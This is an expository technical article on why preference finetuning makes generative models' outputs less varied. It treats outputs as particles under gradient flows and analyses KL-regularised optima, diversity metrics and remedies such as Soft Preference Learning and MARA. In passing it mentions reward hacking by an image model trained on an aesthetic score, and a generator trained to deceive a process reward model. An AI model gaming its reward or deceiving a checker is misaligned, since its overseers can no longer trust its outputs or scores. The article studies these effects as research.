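# Diversity collapse in preference finetuning, explained with particle dynamics and gradient flows

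## Preference finetuning, output diversity and gradient flows

Preference finetuning is a late stage in training a generative model. The model can already write text or make images, and developers adjust it to produce more of what people, or a program standing in for them, prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it with two other post-training methods: instruction tuning, which teaches a language model the form of a reply, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

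Preference finetuning usually improves a model's outputs, but it also tends to make them more alike. This loss of variety in a model's outputs to the same prompt after training is usually called diversity collapse. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a preference-finetuned language model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it frequently gave the doctor the same name and the same family tie to the patient. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained an image model on an aesthetic score. The pictures improved at first, then converged on very similar high-scoring images.

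We can reason about diversity collapse by treating each output as a particle in a space of possible outputs, and training as a set of forces that move the particles. Some forces pull particles towards outputs that people like, while others push particles apart. The theory of gradient flows describes steepest descent for whole distributions. We can use it to identify which part of a training objective keeps the particles spread out, and how strongly.

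### From comparisons to a training objective

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. For one prompt a judge sees two outputs and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every output x has a reward r(x), and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

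The function σ is the logistic curve. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. In the common design that Lambert describes, it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. This raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's when the network ranks a pair wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin.

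Maximising r alone would let the model wander into strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard remedy is the KL-regularised objective. Write q for the distribution of outputs that the model in training gives for one prompt, and p_ref for that of the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference finetuning. The objective is to maximise

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q‖p_ref).

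The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over samples x from q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly the KL term keeps the model close to the reference. KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(model‖target) is called reverse KL, and KL(target‖model) is called forward KL.

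Three families of methods pursue this objective or something close to it.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the pairs. It then samples outputs from q, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with the KL term as a penalty.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate reward model and treats β log(q(x)/p_ref(x)) as the reward, fitting it to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.
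- Training by reward gradients, which Clark and colleagues call DRaFT, computes how the score would change if the image changed slightly, and carries that slope back through the sampling steps into the network's weights. It needs a differentiable reward, and in return it raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did.

The reward r(x) is computed for each output separately, regardless of what else the model produces for the same prompt, so a model that always returned its best output would maximise the average reward. Any pressure towards variety has to come from the KL term. Rafailov and colleagues give preserving diversity as one reason for including that term, but Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss of diversity. Whether the KL term preserves or reduces diversity depends on the objective's exact optimum, the tilted distribution, which is proportional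 to p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β).

### Three losses behind one word

Suppose the reference model produces four kinds of composition when prompted for a picture of a dog on a beach: a close-up, a silhouette at sunset, a dog in mid-run and a dog asleep. Each kind is a mode, a cluster of similar outputs. Pictures within a mode still vary in breed, light and angle.

Finetuning can reduce this variety in three ways. Modes can vanish, so that the model never draws the sleeping dog again. All the modes can remain but with very unequal weights, so that the close-up gets most of the probability. Or the model can keep all four compositions in equal shares but lose within-mode spread, so that all the close-ups look alike. A user who wants one good picture may not mind any of these losses. Someone who samples sixteen attempts at a hard problem cares a lot about missing and rare modes, but very little about variation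 in wording within each mode.

The common metrics register these losses unevenly.

| Metric | Fewer modes | Unequal mode weights | Less within-mode spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Weakly when modes are many | Yes | Yes, if the spread is large enough to matter beside the gaps between modes |
| Vendi score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Count of distinct answers | Yes | Only when a mode becomes too rare to turn up | No |
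| pass@k | Only if the lost modes held correct answers | Only if correct modes become rare | No |

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a diversity measure based on an n × n matrix that holds the similarity of every pair of n outputs (1 for identical outputs, 0 for wholly unlike ones). The matrix divided by n has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ that sum to one, and the Vendi score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). The score is an effective number of different outputs, ranging from 1 when all n are identical to n when all are wholly unlike each other.

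If outputs in different modes have zero similarity, the Vendi score is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the mode weights, multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the modes' individual scores. If each of the four beach compositions has an internal score of 2 and a weight of one quarter, the total is 4 × 2 = 8. Removing two modes reduces it to 2 × 2 = 4. Keeping all four but giving the close-up 81% of the probability, with the other three sharing the rest equally, also reduces it to about 4. So does keeping the weights equal but making all pictures within each mode identical, which gives 4 × 1 = 4. A halved Vendi score could therefore reflect any of these three losses, and the clusters must be examined separately to determine which occurred.

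Mean pairwise distance has a different weakness, in that it can change little or even rise when modes disappear. If outputs are distance 1 apart when they come from different modes and 0 otherwise, going from sixteen equal modes to eight lowers the mean only from 0.94 to 0.88, while the Vendi score falls from 16 to 8. With three equal clusters at 0, ½ and 1 on a line, deleting the middle one raises the mean from 0.44 to 0.50.

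Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on data in which they varied the number of groups, the evenness of group sizes and the distance between groups, one at a time. No measure responded to only one of the three. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular choice in earlier work, did well on simulated points, but its correlation with the true ordering fell to about half on Wikipedia sentences, and they advise against using it. The benchmark does not vary the spread inside a group, so it doesn't show how well any of these measures tracks that loss.

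To count distinct answers, one needs a rule for when two answers are the same, often a classifier that assigns each output to a known category. The count also depends on the number of samples. In sixteen samples, a mode with 25% of the probability appears at least once 99% of the time, while a mode with 1% appears only 15% of the time, so a small experiment will usually record the rarer mode as lost. The count also doesn't measure how much probability each mode holds or how much the outputs within it vary. Friedman and Dieng found image generators that covered every category of a labelled dataset but were still less diverse than the data.

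pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It measures coverage of useful modes, and only on tasks with checkable answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give a case where it hides a collapse almost entirely. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, all the versions of the language model Olmo 3 that they tested solved 94–97% within sixteen attempts, including a fully post-trained version whose sixteen answers had a Vendi score of about 1.3. Surface measures can mislead in the opposite direction. In story writing, one line of Olmo 3 models went from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct word sequences during post-training, while the mean distance between the stories' meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The vocabulary had grown richer and the stories more alike.

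Work on images mostly measures diversity by averaging over pairs. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the mean pairwise distance under LPIPS and DreamSim, two learned measures of how different two images look. A small drop in mean pairwise distance is poor evidence that the modes survived, and much of the evidence on image models has this weakness.

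### Outputs as moving particles

Let each sample from the model be a point x in a continuous space, and let training move it with a velocity v(x). The function v is a velocity field: it gives a direction and a speed at every place. Many particles moving together change the density q, and the continuity equation says how:

∂q/∂t = −∇·(q v).

The right-hand side is the net inflow of probability at a point, so the density falls where more flows out than in. Yao and Zhang (2026) derive the equation in *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*. They take any smooth function φ and follow its average over the particles. Along each particle's path, φ changes at the rate ∇φ·v, so the average changes at the rate ∫ q ∇φ·v dx. Integration by parts turns this into −∫ φ ∇·(q v) dx. The rate also equals ∫ φ ∂q/∂t dx, and since the two integrals agree for every φ, the equation follows.

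Now suppose that training should lower some quantity F(q) that depends on the whole distribution. Ordinary calculus asks how a function changes when its input moves a little. The counterpart here is the first variation, δF/δq, the rate at which F changes when a little probability is added at the point x. Formally, for a small change εχ whose total mass is zero,

F(q + εχ) ≈ F(q) + ε ∫ (δF/δq)(x) χ(x) dx.

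One can picture the first variation as a landscape over the space of outputs. Where it is high, extra probability is costly; where it is low, extra probability helps. Combining it with the continuity equation gives the speed at which F changes as the particles move:

dF/dt = ∫ q v·∇(δF/δq) dx.

Many velocity fields lower F. The Wasserstein gradient flow uses the one that lowers it fastest for a given amount of motion, where the amount of motion is the average squared speed of the particles. That field is

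v = −∇(δF/δq),

so every particle runs straight downhill on the landscape. The landscape changes as they run, because it depends on q. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, shows that the same flow arises from a sequence of small steps, each of which balances a reduction in F against the cost of transporting probability to its new place.

The most useful case is F(q) = KL(q‖p) for a fixed target p. Write it as ∫ q log q dx − ∫ q log p dx. Adding a little probability at x changes the first integral at the rate log q(x) + 1 and the second at the rate log p(x). Hence

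δF/δq = log q − log p + 1,

and, since the constant has no slope,

v = ∇log p − ∇log q.

The first term points towards higher target probability and does not depend on the other particles. The second term points towards lower model density, so it pushes particles out of crowded regions. This repulsion depends entirely on where the other particles are. By itself, it spreads probability as heat spreads through a metal bar, because the flow that Peyré derives for maximising entropy is the heat equation.

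In a one-dimensional example, the target is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is a normal distribution with the same mean but standard deviation 0.5. For a particle at x = 0.5, the attraction is −0.5, towards the centre, and the repulsion is +2, away from it. The particle therefore moves outwards, and the cloud widens until its standard deviation reaches 1, where the two forces cancel everywhere. Without the repulsion, the velocity is −x, so every particle moves to the centre and the cloud shrinks to a point even though the target is broad.

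The same recipe applies to preference finetuning. Taking F as minus the KL-regularised objective gives

v = ∇r + β∇log p_ref − β∇log q.

Particles move towards higher reward and towards outputs that are likely under the reference model, and they repel one another with strength β. Slocum and colleagues report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so the repulsion has a small weight, though its relative effect depends on the scale of the reward. The basic form of DRaFT maximises expected reward alone, so β is zero and there is no repulsion. The convergence that Clark and colleagues saw is therefore unsurprising. They interpret it as reward hacking, a sign of faults in the reward, but the particle picture suggests that a better reward would also have narrowed the outputs if it had sharp peaks.

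Independent particle motion does not explain all of the observed collapse. Each particle climbs whichever peak lies uphill from where it starts, so a reward with several peaks should leave several tight clusters. The modes would survive, but the spread within each would be lost. A model that ends up producing one image has also lost modes, so there must be another cause. Real training updates network weights that all outputs share, so the particles do not move independently.

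### Kernels, and the trouble with text

To compute the repulsion one needs ∇log q, and for most image models nobody can evaluate q directly. There are only samples. A kernel k(x, y) gets round this by scoring how similar two outputs are. The Gaussian kernel is the usual example:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²).

The bandwidth h is the distance over which the kernel counts outputs as similar. Averaging k(x, y) over the samples y gives a smoothed estimate of the density at x. The slope of this estimate's logarithm points from x to the kernel-weighted mean of the samples, and its length is the distance between them divided by h². Repulsion therefore pushes x away from the local average. *On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models* (Gretton, Wenliang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for the slope to connect a recent type of image generator to the KL flow.

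If three samples lie on a line at 0, 1 and 4, the samples at 1 and 4 push the one at 0 to the left. With a kernel bandwidth of h = 1, their similarities to the sample at 0 are 0.61 and 0.0003, and the push is 0.38, nearly all of it from the sample at 1. With h = 3, the similarities are 0.95 and 0.41, and the push falls to 0.12, with 63% of it from the sample at 4. A small bandwidth therefore separates near-duplicates but has little effect between clusters, while a large one acts between clusters but weakens the repulsion within them. Methods such as Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) use kernels of this kind to compute the forces between samples.

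All of this assumes that an output can change by a small amount. Images satisfy this assumption well enough, because pixel values and the features that networks extract from them form a continuous space in which a small move produces a slightly different picture. Text is discrete, so no sentence lies a hundredth of the way from one sentence to another. Rafailov and colleagues say this is why RLHF on language needs reinforcement learning instead of direct differentiation.

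The particle picture holds for language models in two weaker forms. The first uses an embedding model, a network that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby points. Distances and kernels are then well defined, but moving a point through that space may not lead to an actual sentence, and the result depends on what the embedding encodes. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding built to capture style, the measures could no longer detect variety of meaning. In the second form, the texts stay fixed and training changes only their probabilities, as in the Fisher–Rao flow.

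## The distribution the training objective asks for

The derivation of the tilted distribution does not use a distance between outputs, so it holds for text as well as images. A perfect optimiser would return this distribution if it had unlimited computing power and a model that could represent any distribution. When the tilted distribution has little variety, a collapsed model is the correct solution to the training problem, and a better optimiser will not fix the collapse.

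### The exact optimum

Write the tilted distribution as

p_β(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log p_β(x) − β log p_ref(x) + β log Z. If we put this expression in place of the reward in the KL-regularised objective, the terms in log p_ref cancel and leave

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q‖p_ref) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p_β).

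Only the last term depends on q, and it reaches its best value, zero, when q = p_β. Maximising the objective therefore minimises the reverse KL from the model to the tilted distribution. In the particle dynamics, the attraction ∇r + β∇log p_ref equals β∇log p_β, so the velocity is β(∇log p_β − ∇log q), which is also zero when q = p_β.

The constant Z drops out when we compare two outputs:

p_β(x₁) / p_β(x₂) = [p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂)] × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β).

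The optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by e raised to the reward gap divided by β. The same formula holds for whole modes if the reward is constant within each. If two modes are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.1 the factor is e¹, about 2.7, and the modes get 73% and 27% of the probability. With β = 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the higher-reward mode gets more than 99.99%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting, which would make the factor more than 10⁴³.

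Only the ratio r/β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Whether a value of β is small or large depends on the reward gaps between good outputs. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses the same optimal distribution for image models and describes its limit as β goes to zero. If a single image has the highest reward, the distribution concentrates on that image.

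Tilting also narrows each mode. Let the reference be a normal distribution with variance 1, and let the reward be −x²/2, which peaks at the centre with curvature 1. The tilted distribution is proportional to exp(−x²/2 − x²/2β), another normal distribution, with variance

β / (1 + β).

This mode's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.30 at β = 0.1 and to 0.10 at β = 0.01, while its total probability stays the same.

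The narrowing can in turn shift probability between modes, even when their best outputs earn the same reward. For example, two equally likely modes of this kind might have the same maximum reward, but with curvature 1 around the maximum in the first and curvature 4 in the second. At β = 0.01, the first mode ends up with twice the probability of the second, because more of its outputs score nearly as well as its best. If the outputs vary in ten independent directions instead of one, the ratio is nearly a thousand to one.

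### How a 60/40 split of opinion becomes 98/2

When the reward comes from preference data, the gaps reflect how far people agree. If a share p of raters prefer output A to output B, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). Inserting this gap in the odds formula, with a reference that gives A and B equal probability, yields odds of

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises these odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's choice 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues prove this result and give the example of an 80/20 split, which becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The same amplification applies to political disagreements and to choices between two synonyms.

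They blame the KL term for it, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the blame on maximising average reward and argues that the KL term merely opposes the collapse. Splitting the divergence in two helps to settle the matter:

KL(q‖p_ref) = H(q, p_ref) − H(q).

The cross-entropy H(q, p_ref) is the average of −log p_ref(x) over the model's outputs, and it is low when the reference finds those outputs likely. The entropy H(q) is the average of −log q(x), and it is high when the model spreads its probability widely. A model that maximised only reward minus cross-entropy would always return the single output that scores best on that objective. Only the entropy rewards variety, and it produces the repulsion between particles. The KL term therefore opposes collapse, because it includes the entropy. Its drawback is that one coefficient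 controls both the entropy and the cross-entropy, so a developer who wants more variety must also hold the model closer to the reference.

Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each half its own coefficient. It maximises

E_q[r(x)] + α H(q) − β H(q, p_ref),

and its optimum is proportional to p_ref(x)^(β/α) exp(r(x)/α). Setting α = β recovers the usual objective. In the particle picture, the repulsion now has strength α while the pull to the reference keeps strength β. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, raising α to 0.2 turns the 60/40 split into 88/12 instead of 98/2, and α = 1 reproduces 60/40 exactly.

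The new optimum is the old one raised to the power β/α and renormalised, so α/β acts as a temperature on whole outputs and leaves their ranking by probability unchanged. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens each next-token distribution separately, which gives a long text many chances to pick a bad token, after which the rest may become incoherent. In the stories about a doctor and a relative, ordinary sampling at temperature 1.4 varied the names and relationships but also produced strings of non-words, while Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 gave similar variety with much less garbled text.

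For a larger comparison, they finetuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences between chat replies and sampled 16 replies to each of 500 held-out prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine combinations, and a better trade-off than methods that also cut off unlikely tokens during sampling on six.

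In mathematics, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. But on hard grade-school problems, which a similar model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% when each had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84. Repetition explains part of the gap, since 30–40% of DPO's 128 solutions duplicated earlier ones. Compared with the starting model, DPO made the stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions less accurate, while larger values of α made them more accurate without lowering the share of correct answers.

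Quality declines if α rises too far, because flattening the distribution raises the probability of every unlikely output, and far more of these are bad than good. Some disagreement in the data is also error, and the objective treats careless labels the same way as minority preferences. Raters in the chat dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that amplifying the majority can reduce this noise, as a majority vote would.

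### Equal rewards preserve the reference model's odds

A checker that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0 creates no reward gap between correct answers. The exponential factor between them is therefore 1, and their odds at the optimum are the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for every β. If the reference model uses one correct method fifteen times as often as another, so does the perfectly trained model. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change that ratio.

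A lopsided reference also distorts ordinary preference training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a reference that gives two responses 99% and 1%. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the rare response and β = 1. The optimum multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds, which still gives the common response 98.5%. The paper calls the extreme case preference collapse and shows that it persists when the KL penalty is replaced with any other f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL.

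When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, the two effects can cancel. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the one value of β at which two outputs end up equally likely:

β = (r(x₂) − r(x₁)) / (log p_ref(x₁) − log p_ref(x₂)).

In their simulation, the output more likely under the reference has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05, and the other has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. They are equally probable at β = 0.13, according to the formula. The higher-reward output gets 44% of their combined probability at β = 0.15, 65% at 0.10, and practically all at 0.01. The two coexist only in a narrow range of β, and each other pair of outputs has its own range, so a single β usually won't balance many modes.

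A common suggestion is to reverse the divergence. People often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, because a model that is too simple to match a target with several peaks will fit one peak under reverse KL and stretch over all of them under forward KL. A model flexible enough to match the target reaches the same distribution under either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping the penalty in the training objective does something else. With β KL(p_ref‖q) as the penalty, the optimum becomes

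q(x) = β p_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This is a new target, and the training gradient isn't that of a forward KL towards any fixed distribution. For two equally likely modes with a reward gap of 0.1, the two penalties compare as follows.

| β | Shares with penalty KL(q‖p_ref) | Shares with penalty KL(p_ref‖q) |
|---|---|---|
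| 0.1 | 73% / 27% | 71% / 29% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% / 0.005% | 95% / 5% |
| 0.001 | More than 10⁴³ to 1 | 99.5% / 0.5% |

Under the forward penalty, the weaker mode's share still shrinks, but roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. When rewards are equal, the formula again gives the reference model's odds.

### Changing the reward to change the target

If the target lacks variety, one can define a better target. GX-Chen and colleagues do so with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which alters the rewards in each batch of samples before an ordinary training step:

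1. Choose a threshold τ above which an output counts as good.
2. Among the good outputs in the batch, find the one most likely under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good output x with r(z) + β(log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(x)).
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The bonus in step 3 is larger for outputs that are less likely under the reference, and it exactly offsets their lower probability. With the new reward, the tilted distribution gives every good output the same unnormalised weight, p_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). The change in reward is small. At β = 0.001, a correct answer one-fifteenth as likely as the anchor receives a bonus of 0.0027.

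In the simplest test, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either answer if the format was correct. Ordinary training collapsed to a single answer in all but one of the runs, across several values of β and random seeds. Most of the collapsed runs chose 1, the more likely answer under the reference model. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often and kept the correct format.

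This experiment supports the remedy better than the explanation. With equal rewards, the optimum should keep the reference model's odds of 1 versus 2, so it would be completely collapsed only if the reference was already nearly certain. Those odds also cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a related finding by Gai and colleagues that KL-regularised training on checkable answers amplifies the reference model's imbalance among the correct answers. Part of this collapse must therefore come from the training dynamics rather than the optimum.

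The second test used open-ended chat, a learned reward model and a small Qwen model. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each model gave ten answers per prompt.

| Training | Reward on the test prompts | Distinct answers out of ten | Mean distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
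| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's gain is within the noise and the forward-KL version's gain is about two standard errors. Neither version's answers differed in meaning as much as the untrained model's did.

The results for drug design are similarly mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a method that trains a language model to write molecules, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations. The number of unique molecules with a reward above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. The number of structurally distinct groups of molecules fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second. At another setting of a REINVENT parameter, MARA found fewer molecules on the second task, 5,353 compared with 5,544 without it.

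MARA's target may explain this pattern. It makes individual good outputs equally likely, so a mode's share depends on how many good outputs it contains. If one solution method has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, uniform probability over wordings makes the first method a hundred times as likely as the second. Weighting modes equally would require some way to recognise that two outputs belong to the same mode. A kernel can provide this, but MARA deliberately does without it.

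Other methods also change the target. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* redistributes the training signal among correct answers to make them equally likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward r(x) by q(x), the model's probability of producing it. If each update treats this scaled reward as a fixed number, training performs gradient ascent on Σ r(x) log q(x), which is largest when q is proportional to r. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 then get probabilities of 53% and 47%. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) pursues the same target in continuous outcome spaces.

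### Why full support is not coverage

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They train a model to detect faulty reasoning steps written by a generator that learns to deceive it, and they want the generator's errors to stay varied. Their appendix proves that KL regularisation gives the generator full support, meaning that every possible output has a probability above zero. If p_ref(x) is positive for every x, then so is p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β), because an exponential is always positive. They conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a distribution with low support.

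The lemma is correct, but it sets no useful lower limit on the probability. Since Z is at most exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward, the best general guarantee is

p_β(x) ≥ p_ref(x) exp(−(r_max − r(x)) / β).

For an output whose reward is 1 below the maximum, the exponential factor is 0.00005 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁻⁴⁴ at β = 0.01. Such an output has positive probability, but nobody will ever see it. Juneja and colleagues note that the distribution concentrates near the highest-reward outputs as β goes to zero.

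Mode coverage means that a good mode keeps appreciable probability, and how much it needs depends on how many samples a user draws. To appear at least once in sixteen samples with 95% confidence, a mode needs about 17% of the probability. If two modes start equally likely, the weaker one keeps that much only when the reward gap is below about 1.6β. This limit is about 0.16 at β = 0.1 and 0.016 at β = 0.01, and the latter may well be smaller than the reward model's error.

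### When the model cannot represent the target

This assumes that the model can reach the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what happens when it cannot, for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a KL term, every distribution that contains only correct answers earns the same maximum reward, whether it repeats one answer or uses them all. A small KL term breaks the tie. As β goes to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. For a perfect optimiser, a tiny β therefore preserves variety among correct answers when rewards are binary, but severely reduces it when they are graded.

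Little is gained by making β tiny in any case. If the reference is correct with probability A, the tilted distribution is correct with probability

A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β)).

A reference model that is right 10% of the time reaches 90% at β = 0.23 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and compute β from it, since the same β gives different success rates for weak and strong reference models.

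The trouble starts when no setting of the model's weights produces the filtered model. The optimiser must then choose among imperfect candidates. Going from a candidate q to a candidate q′ changes the objective by

(gain in the probability of a correct answer) − β [KL(q′‖p_ref) − KL(q‖p_ref)].

Narrowing from n equally likely correct answers to one of them raises the KL divergence by log n. At β = 0.01, a gain of five percentage points in correctness therefore outweighs the KL penalty for keeping only one of 148 answers. At β = 0.1, the same gain doesn't outweigh the penalty for keeping only one of two. A language model can easily memorise one correct answer token by token, but to reproduce the right proportions over all correct answers, it must coordinate its choices at every branching point, which is much harder and for some checkers impossible. A small β thus favours narrow solutions that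 are slightly more reliable. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, with no formal guarantee.

He illustrates it with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 sequences, the nine whose first and last symbols match are correct, and the reference produces one of these 35% of the time. The model in training chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last symbol cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.5 it spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2 it put 97% on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences whose middle symbol differs from the other two, which the trained model had almost stopped producing at the two lower values of β.

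Limited memory accounts for only part of this loss. A model of this kind that is always correct can use at most three sequences, one for each middle symbol, because the middle symbol must determine both of its neighbours. Perfect accuracy therefore rules out six of the nine sequences. The further drop from three sequences to one occurred because the training run did not find the better solution. Spreading probability over 000, 111 and 222 is just as accurate as repeating 000 and stays closer to the reference, so it scores higher at every β.

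One alternative is to minimise KL(p\*‖q), where p\* is the filtered model. This is the forward KL to a chosen target, unlike the forward penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse, and it heavily penalises the model for giving any correct answer almost no probability. The reverse divergence KL(q‖p\*) is unusable here because it is infinite whenever the model gives a wrong answer any probability. In the three-symbol example, the model that minimises the forward KL covers the correct sequences far better but is right only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference. A model that cannot represent the target has to give up accuracy or coverage, depending on the divergence.

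Dymetman also trained a model with enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly. It still collapsed when training started from the reference with a small β, because the steep early gain from correctness drove it towards a single answer before it got near the optimum. Starting from a solution already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, even though the objective and its optimum were the same.

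## How probability moves during training: transport and reweighting

Training can change a model's outputs in two ways. It can move the outputs themselves, for example by making every picture of a dog on a beach slightly brighter, or it can keep the same outputs and make some more common and others rarer. The Wasserstein gradient flow only moves outputs, and the Fisher–Rao flow only changes their probabilities. On the KL-regularised objective, both flows converge to the tilted distribution, but they lose different kinds of variety on the way. If training stops early, the kind of variety lost therefore depends on the flow.

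### Moving the outputs

In the transport flow, an output at x moves with the velocity derived earlier,

v = ∇r + β∇log p_ref − β∇log q.

The three terms are the reward force, the reference force and the repulsion.

When β is zero, only the reward force remains, so each output climbs to the peak uphill from where it started. The starting points that lead to the same peak form its basin, and outputs never cross between basins. Suppose 70% of the reference model's beach pictures lie in the basin of the best close-up and 30% in the basin of the best sleeping dog. These shares stay the same even if the sleeping dog earns a much higher reward, but all the pictures within each basin converge on a single image.

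A Gaussian example gives the speed. Let the reference be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the reward be −κx²/2, where κ is its curvature. The model then stays normal, with some variance V, and the three forces on an output at x are −κx, −βx and βx/V. The variance is the average of x², which changes at the average of 2x times the velocity, so

dV/dt = −2(κ + β)V + 2β.

Starting from V = 1, the solution is

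V(t) = V∞ + (1 − V∞) e^(−2(κ+β)t), where V∞ = β/(κ + β).

The final value V∞ is the variance of the tilted distribution. When β is small compared with κ, β affects where the narrowing stops but has almost no effect on its speed. With κ = 1, the standard deviation at t = 1 is 0.44 for β = 0.1, 0.38 for β = 0.01 and 0.37 for β = 0. By t = 3, these values fall to 0.30, 0.11 and 0.05. The reference force also points to the centre, so only the repulsion stops the narrowing.

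### Changing their probabilities

In the reweighting flow, outputs stay where they are, and each one's probability grows or shrinks according to how it compares with the average:

∂q/∂t = q (f − E_q[f]), where f = r − β log(q/p_ref).

Biologists know this as the replicator equation, with f as the fitness of a type in a population. Dividing by q gives an equation for log(q/p_ref) at each output separately, apart from a term that is the same for all outputs. If training starts from the reference model, the solution is

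log(q/p_ref) = r (1 − e^(−βt))/β + constant.

At every moment, the model is therefore a tilted distribution, but with a strength of β/(1 − e^(−βt)) instead of β. This effective strength starts out infinite and falls towards β, so stopping early acts like choosing a larger β and may be the only reason a short run looks diverse. For times well below 1/β, it is about 1/t, whatever the value of β. At t = 10, it is 0.105 for β = 0.01 and about 0.10 for β = 0.001 or β = 0. With β = 0.01, two modes that start equally likely and have a reward gap of 0.1 have probabilities of 72% and 28% at t = 10, compared with 99.995% and 0.005% at the optimum.

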